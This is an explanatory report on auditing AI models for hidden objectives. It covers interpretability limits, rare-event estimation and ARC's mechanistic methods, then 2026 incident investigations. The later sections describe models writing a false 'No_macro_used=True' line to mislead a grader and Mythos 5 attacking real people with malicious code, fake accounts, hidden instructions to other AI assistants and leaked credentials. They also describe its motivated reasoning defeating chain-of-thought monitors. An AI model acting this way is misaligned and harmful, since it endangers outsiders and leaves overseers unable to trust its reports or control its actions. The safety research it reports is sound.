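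The main objection is that these theorems concern worst cases. At least one network of each size is hard to analyse, but trained networks might have structure that makes them easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle but think the evidence so far is against it. They also show that the single-input problems can be translated into a standard logic problem, which existing solvers often handle well in practice.

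Redundancy might also help an inspector who wants to show that a model favours dependence, since finding one circuit is enough. If the model has many circuits for one task, as in GPT-2, a search is more likely to find one of them. But redundancy also makes it harder to show that a model doesn't favour dependence, because the inspector has to exclude every such circuit.

Inspection therefore provably requires a lot of computation in the worst case, and is conjectured to do so for trained language models. The theorems describe how the required computation grows with model size, so the hard questions get harder as models get larger. They also apply to individual neurons in a transformer, because transformers contain multilayer perceptrons. But they don't rule out finding a particular objective by a lucky guess or a good heuristic, and auditors have found planted objectives both ways.

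### Behaviour too rare to sample

An objective may act only in unusual situations, such as when a model has control of a payment system and nobody is due to review its work. If no such situation is among the inputs inspected, the output contains no sign of it. The chance of this is a matter of arithmetic. If a model misbehaves on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent inputs all look clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, an inspector needs enough clean samples that a model with that rate would have passed only 5% of the time:

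$$(1 - 10^{-6})^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999999} \approx 3{,}000{,}000$$

A model that fails on average once in a million samples would still show no failures in a test of one million samples 37% of the time. Ruling out that failure rate with 95% confidence takes about 3 million samples without a failure, assuming the inspector recognises every failure. If the inspector misses half of them, it takes about 6 million.

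Even the 3 million samples give a weak guarantee for a widely used model. At a failure rate of one in a million, a model that answers a billion requests a day would fail on about a thousand of them. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes 3 billion clean samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes how large-scale use can turn improbable outputs into "eventual certainties", and it treats probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ as too low to estimate by simple sampling.

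The samples must also resemble real use. If a model detects that questions are tests, even three million of them show little about how it behaves elsewhere. Samples also can't cover situations that first arise after they are collected.

Tools that read activations avoid the problem only partly, because someone must first run the model on an input. They need fewer samples if an objective leaves a trace even when it isn't affecting the output. The evidence for such traces is mixed. The Jacobian lens detected traces of one planted objective on unrelated requests, but it showed signs of fraud in the cheating model only on coding prompts.

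Inspectors can also search for the rare cases instead of waiting for them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on small transformers. In one of their methods, importance sampling, the researcher looks for inputs that tend to produce the rare output, tests those far more often than they would naturally occur, and corrects the count afterwards. For example, if an inspector draws risky inputs at 1,000 times their natural rate and finds 50 failures in 10,000 runs, the natural failure rate from such inputs is about five in a million:

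$$\frac{50}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 5 \times 10^{-6}$$

The other method fitted a distribution to the model's output scores and extrapolated it to outputs too rare to observe. Importance sampling did better than this method, and both did better than plain sampling.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* uses a third approach, which breaks a rare event into stages. The researcher finds inputs that bring the model somewhat closer to the output in question, then looks among similar inputs for ones that bring it closer still. If there are six stages and one input in ten passes each stage, the event has a probability of one in a million. Estimating that probability with a thousand samples per stage would take 6,000 runs.

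All these methods require someone to first specify the output to look for. They also work best when some inputs come close to producing it. If an objective stays completely inactive until an exact condition holds, a search gets no signal that it is nearing that condition.

The sample count can be proved if the inputs are independent and the check is reliable, but nobody has measured how rarely a real hidden objective would cause harmful behaviour. Scale makes the problem worse mainly because more users expose a model to more unusual situations. A slight preference that affects every answer is not rare, so three million samples would be more than enough to include it, though it may be hard to recognise.

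### Estimating rare behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small group that works on the theory of AI safety, wants to calculate such probabilities from the weights, without waiting for a failure to appear. A single neuron shows how this could work. Suppose it multiplies two independent inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. If each input follows a standard bell curve, the total does too, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The neuron's average output is then

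$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 2.0$$

The chance that the neuron's output exceeds 25, five standard deviations above the mean, is about 3 in 10 million. An inspector can calculate both figures without running the neuron, but would need about 10 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one such output by sampling.

Later layers are harder because their inputs no longer follow a bell curve and are no longer independent. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, carries summary statistics from each layer to the next, including averages, variances, correlations between pairs of neurons, and similar measures for larger groups. Tracking more statistics generally gives better estimates but takes more computing.

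The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the network and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how strict this standard is. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs and a rough analysis predicts an average output of 0, but the first hundred inputs tested all produce 1. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. The mechanistic estimate is only 100/1,024, or about 0.1, until someone finds a structural reason to change the prediction for the remaining inputs. Under the same standard, a model's good behaviour in every test would not count as evidence of how it behaves in untested situations.

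Knowing the structure can also greatly reduce the number of samples the estimate needs. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. An inspector who knows this can estimate each probability separately and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would take around 10¹⁸ samples to observe the catastrophe once.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports success on multilayer perceptrons with random weights. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of its method beat sampling across a wide range of amounts of computation, and sometimes matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The method did especially well on rare events, sometimes estimating probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, with about as much arithmetic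 as N samples would take. At probabilities that small, N samples would usually contain no cases, so plain sampling is essentially useless.

A theorem supports these results, but according to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), it covers only the average error over networks with random weights as their width grows without limit. Greater width therefore helps, but greater depth makes the method less efficient. Training is the bigger obstacle because it creates specific dependencies among many neurons, and the current method discards most of these dependencies as negligible. ARC hopes to record this structure as it forms during training and pass it to the estimator as "advice".

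The general claim behind this work, the matching sampling principle, is a conjecture that for any type of network, a mechanistic method given a short enough description of the network's structure can do at least as well as sampling in the same time. In *Returning to ARC*, the group's executive director thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but puts the chance of finding them with reasonable resources at "less than 50-50". The director also gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

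Even complete success would leave a model partly opaque. ARC expects the description to be up to about as large as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the description to estimate the probability of an event, so a developer might learn that a model is dangerous without learning why. Someone must also define that event, which is easier for password theft than for advice that makes a client slightly more dependent.

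### A goal with no single location

Many inspection methods look for a direction, a feature or a circuit that represents the model's goal, which assumes that the goal has a location. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* warns against this assumption in the case of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training for the sake of some other goal. According to the post, deception "doesn't live in any single component" but depends on how the components interact. Checking neurons one at a time therefore can't clear a model, because no single neuron can be deceptive even if the model is.

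A search that tests components one at a time could miss an effect spread across many of them. Suppose a model chooses between two contract clauses, one of which makes the client more dependent. A thousand components each add 0.001 to that clause's score, and the model converts the total into a probability with the same logistic formula that a linear probe uses. Together they raise the probability of choosing the clause from 50% to 73%. Removing any one component lowers it by only 0.02 percentage points, which an inspector would hardly notice. Removing all thousand would return it to 50%, but the separate tests give the inspector no reason to group them.

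The networks that researchers understand best offer some support for this. The Sokoban network's goal was spread across many kernels, and editing the maze network's cheese channels gave only partial control. The three-connection set in GPT-2 is also evidence, since none of its connections was indispensable.

Experiments with planted objectives suggest that a goal can be located inside a model. Wu and Che stopped two models from expressing their planted objectives by suppressing six directions, and the "toxic persona" feature strongly controlled GPT-4o's misalignment. But controlling a behaviour from one place in a model doesn't show that the goal behind it is stored there. Cutting a radio's power cable stops the music, though the music doesn't come from the cable. Researchers also usually plant objectives by narrow training, which leaves unusually clear traces.

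An inspector can test for a shared goal without assuming one exists. Suppose a model favours dependence in programming, hiring and contracts. The inspector finds a change to the activations that removes the preference in programming, then makes the same change while the model does the other two tasks. If the preference disappears there too, the three tasks probably share part of a mechanism. If it remains, the model may have three separate tendencies that happen to favour the same outcome, or the inspector may have changed only the part specific to programming. In both of these cases, the combined effect on users is the same, and a search for one internal goal would miss it.

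ARC proposes breaking the computation into pieces that are simple and independent of one another, so that individually harmless pieces can't combine into a harmful whole. It has done this only for cases such as random networks. The idea that large models have goals without a specific location is a conjecture based on measurements in small models. A goal could be spread across more components in a larger model, but larger models may also rely more on shared representations, so the effect of scale is unknown.

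### What a tool leaves unexplained

Every current method accounts for only part of a model's computation. Sparse autoencoders leave a reconstruction error, and the text from a natural language autoencoder omits information and contains false statements. The unexplained part of the computation could include an objective.

A tool can score highly and still miss something important, because the usual scores measure how much of the activation it reproduces, not how much each part affects the model's output. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, an average direction carries 1/4,096 of the variance, or about 0.024%. A tool that explains 99.9% of the variance could still leave out four such directions, and one that explains 80% could leave out about 800. An objective needs only one direction if later layers respond to it strongly. The swapping experiments with the Jacobian lens showed that size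 and importance can differ, since a small part of each probe had most of the effect on answers.

Researchers can check whether the remainder matters by removing it and running the model on the explained part alone. This is a useful test, but its result depends on what they remove. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared running a circuit with only its own connections to running it with every other outgoing connection from the same components as well. The more lenient second method raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. An explanation can score well because of parts it doesn't mention. The test also covers only the inputs used, so it would miss a remainder that matters once in a million inputs.

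*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report residual risk, the error that remains in the best explanation of a given kind. If even the best circuit poorly predicts how a model responds to experiments, circuits are the wrong kind of explanation for that behaviour. The paper also recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. In one example, probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted better than chance whether a film review was positive. But none did significantly better than probes on copies of BERT with random weights, so the result didn't show that BERT had learned anything about sentiment from training. Without that comparison, an inspector could overestimate how much a tool had explained and underestimate what was left.

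For many inspection tools, researchers have measured how much of the model is left unexplained. The idea that the unexplained part hides an objective is a conjecture, and no experiment has shown how often this happens. The effect of scale is also unclear, because larger dictionaries reduce the error but larger models have more to explain. The measurements so far come from models that were probably not working against inspection, and a more capable model might defeat the tools used on it.

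## Inspection of frontier models before release and after incidents

An auditor who examines an ordinary model has no planted objective to check the findings against, and so has to confirm them another way, such as with the training data or another tool. Developers and outside bodies published several investigations of this kind in 2026. Most began with behaviour someone had already noticed, and used internal tools, if at all, to explain it.

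### Odd behaviour in Claude models

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. Before the model's release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined some of these conversations with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into text. One prompt that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but the NLA's explanations referred to Russian before the model had reached that word. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

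They then counted the languages named in the explanations for five conversations in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The language of the reply appeared in the explanations well before the model began writing it, and other foreign languages rarely appeared. If the NLA had been making up these references, the wrong languages would probably have appeared too.

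The model seemed to focus heavily on the idea that the user's native language was not English. This suggested that someone might have translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, which would teach a model to look for hints of the user's "real" language. The researchers later found faulty training examples of this kind. These are good evidence for the suggested cause because they exist whether or not the NLA's explanations are reliable.

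Another fault looked like dishonesty. An automated audit found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored tool output that was wrong or surprising. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

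The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and looked back at its own answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this. A feature for "ends in 91", active since the original question, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

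The graph is good evidence of where 491 came from, but it doesn't explain why the model didn't mention 492. The lack of earlier references to deception is weaker evidence, because NLAs can miss a thought even when the model writes it down, as they did in the blackmail test.

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview found a more worrying case in a training transcript. The task forbade macros (stored sequences of commands), but the model used one and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. According to the NLA, the model was reasoning about a grader and treated the line as a way to mislead it, though none of this reasoning appeared in what the model wrote.

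The false line is suspicious by itself, and the NLA output suggests who it was written for. A model that aims to satisfy graders could let that aim affect its work in every field where the work is scored, so this case comes closer to a cross-domain objective than the Russian replies do. But it is a single transcript, and the researchers tested the causal role of such reasoning only in Opus 4.6, with the artificial reward for even numbers.

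### The attack on a software maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing how well models could break into computer systems. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag, from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gives models internet access and switches off some safety filters to see what they can do.

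On 28 July the institute's security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the team then reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs with such actions among the 43 that used Mythos 5.

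In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The maintainer did not accept the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

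Mythos 5 had referred to the people it attacked as "personas", so it might have believed they were part of the exercise. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute was still unsure in August what the model had believed. The institute and Anthropic published separate investigations in October.

### What the institute concluded about motive

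The institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation just before the attack. When a task involves more text than a model can process at once, software has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. The researchers added as many as 16 statements to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator replacing its tools, or asked it about the maintainer.

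After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its behaviour didn't change, and with all 16 additions it still continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Missing information therefore can't explain the attack. But the answers don't prove that the model had harm in mind while attacking, because the question itself may have prompted the thought. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with attacks contained any written reasoning about harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

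They also catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument in Mythos 5's defence of its claim that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, found in 90% of its answers, was that the maintainer was a bot because the project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, which gives instructions to an AI coding assistant. But many human programmers use such assistants. Another argument, found in 34% of answers, was that the exercise must have a reliable solution, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise.

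All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability probably didn't cause them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, but say the motive is difficult to analyse.

The investigators' evidence consists of the models' actions, chains of thought and answers, with no data from activations. They acknowledge that the model under investigation produced all of this evidence and that they have no clear way to verify the model's statements. They also say they could not have understood the incident at all without the chain of thought.

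### Whether newer models are better

To see whether the behaviour was a one-off, the institute built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model could attack someone outside the agreed scope. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models, including two of Anthropic's newer ones, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in at most 1% of runs.

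Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. The newer Claude models have low figures, but they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. They considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement comes from better training.

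When they held back, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mainly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5 mainly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to register an email address. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but it also mainly cited practical obstacles, so an easier target or a more capable successor might change that result.

### What Mythos 5's activations added

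An earlier investigation of Mythos 5 combined behavioural tests with evidence from activations. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but an error had left it open. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

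Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic had largely taken this at face value. The company now says that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Several experiments changed its view:

- The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident itself, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only 1% of its actions.
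- Just before the model committed to uploading the package, the researchers added evidence that the internet was real. This raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went on to act outside the test environment in about 45% of runs either way.
- When a line in the tool output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.
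- A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

The last result suggests that the model kept going because of its own recent actions. This effect could also explain some of the institute's findings, since its experiments began after Mythos 5 had planned the attack.

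Anthropic then looked for signs that the model doubted its own statements. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. It detected words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. An NLA gave a similar result. Mythos 5 referred to a simulation in its reasoning for 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%) the NLA's explanations indicated that something was real.

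This may mean that the model had doubts it never wrote down, or that the NLA was describing features of the page and not the model's belief about it. In one example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the NLA described a real one. The page was real, so its features alone could explain the NLA's description. One test would be to run the same NLA on realistic pages in a true simulation and count how often it describes them as real.

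The NLA also labelled some of the model's answers to follow-up questions as rationalisations. This label was stable in 103 of 2,430 answers (about 4%) in which the model called its actions harmless. Anthropic points out that the model openly argued for carrying on in these answers, so the NLA's output may just have been a summary of the text. A more informative check on another model found the signal in 10 of 210 cases where that model carried on with the task, but never reliably in answers where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

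Anthropic considers the internal evidence inconclusive by itself. It trusts chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. The findings from activations agree with the behavioural experiments but add only a little to the case for biased reasoning.

### A drive to finish the task

Both investigations suggest a model that keeps pursuing its task and interprets evidence to fit. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between agents, or attempts to evade oversight. A drive to complete tasks can operate in every domain, but the outcome it leads towards depends on what the user has asked for. It would not make a model consistently favour dependence across software, hiring and contracts.

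Such a drive can still cause harm in many fields. Anthropic mentions that another of its models, Claude Fable 5, rationalised price-fixing in a business simulation after calling it unethical. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that their results cover only cybersecurity exercises.

The cause of the biased reasoning is uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them complete a task, but they lacked information about the training. Anthropic, which had this information, found examples of biased reasoning in its reinforcement learning runs. The rate didn't rise during training, which suggests that the training environments did not directly reward it. The bias might have come from an earlier stage. In another experiment, adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning.

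Biased reasoning also makes monitoring harder. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought after the event. These monitors would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A separate set of monitors, designed to block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour.

### Judging a model's overall risk

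A developer also has to judge whether its models are safe overall, including in situations that nobody has investigated. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this judgement in October.

In a further report in August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. It added that the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating.

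A low risk rating can depend on a model's limited capability as well as its good alignment, and the argument from limited capability weakens with each new model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned, and a 1% chance that it could cause a catastrophe if it were. The overall risk is 0.1%. If the second figure rises to 50% for a more capable successor, the overall risk becomes 5%, even though the successor is no more likely to be misaligned. To keep the same rating, the developer would need much better evidence that the model is aligned or that its safeguards work.

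### What outsiders could inspect

For its March review, METR received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't check the redacted material, but they have an outside reviewer's judgement of whether it matters.

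Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks to review the incidents. METR had access to transcripts from before and after the events and to employees, whom Anthropic allowed to share confidential information. The company's announcement does not mention access to weights or activations. Anthropic also published the full transcript of the PyPI incident, so anyone can read what Mythos 5 wrote, but outsiders can't run their own tools on the model because its weights are secret.

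The UK institute could read the full chains of thought of every model it tested. A small group of researchers from the institute and Anthropic could also study the unredacted transcripts of the July incident, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. The researchers could not test their main explanation of the model's behaviour because they lacked information about its training.

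Testing before release was also voluntary. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that September's release was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. The institute later included Mythos 5.1 in its investigation of the incident, after the model was already available.

Outside investigators in 2026 could check much of the behavioural evidence, but the published evidence from Mythos 5's activations came from its own developer. The main exception is open models, several of which have trained NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released along with their training code. Others can use these to test the method, though not to test Anthropic's findings about its own models.

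### What interpretability research should aim for

Incident investigations and slower research need the same staff, so interpretability teams have had to decide which matters more. For years, Anthropic's team aimed to understand neural networks completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's method as breaking a network into interpretable components and working out how they interact to produce behaviour.

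The case for full reverse-engineering is that a partial explanation can't show that a model lacks an objective, because the unexplained part might contain one. With a full explanation, researchers could also predict behaviour in untested situations. For example, researchers who understood how paths grow in the Sokoban network could devise a case in which it takes the longer route. But some of that network's channels remain unexplained, even though it is tiny compared with a large language model.

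In December 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. The team chooses problems where its skills give it an advantage and measures progress by empirical feedback.

This approach makes failures easier to see. A diagram of a network's mechanism can look convincing and still be wrong or useless, whereas researchers can check whether a tool meant to detect lying beats a simple probe. However, they can only measure success on problems they already know about, so a tool that performs well on all of them may still miss a kind of objective nobody has thought to test for.

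Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that over the past year the team had shifted its priorities towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

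Lindsey gives two main reasons for the urgency. Reading what models write may become less informative, since Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could. Serious incidents have also made it necessary to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. In the Mythos 5 investigation, for example, the question was a natural one for interpretability, but the tools yielded only a weak answer.

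Some researchers would therefore rely mainly on other kinds of evidence. Sheffield and colleagues, for example, prefer designs that keep reasoning in text, and the most helpful tools in *AuditBench* also worked with text. UK AISI also emphasises containment, arguing in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

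Containment doesn't require anyone to know a model's motives. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But a model that drafts contracts or screens job applicants has to influence the outside world to be useful, so isolation can't prevent a slight bias in that work. An inspector would have to find the bias in the model's output or its activations.
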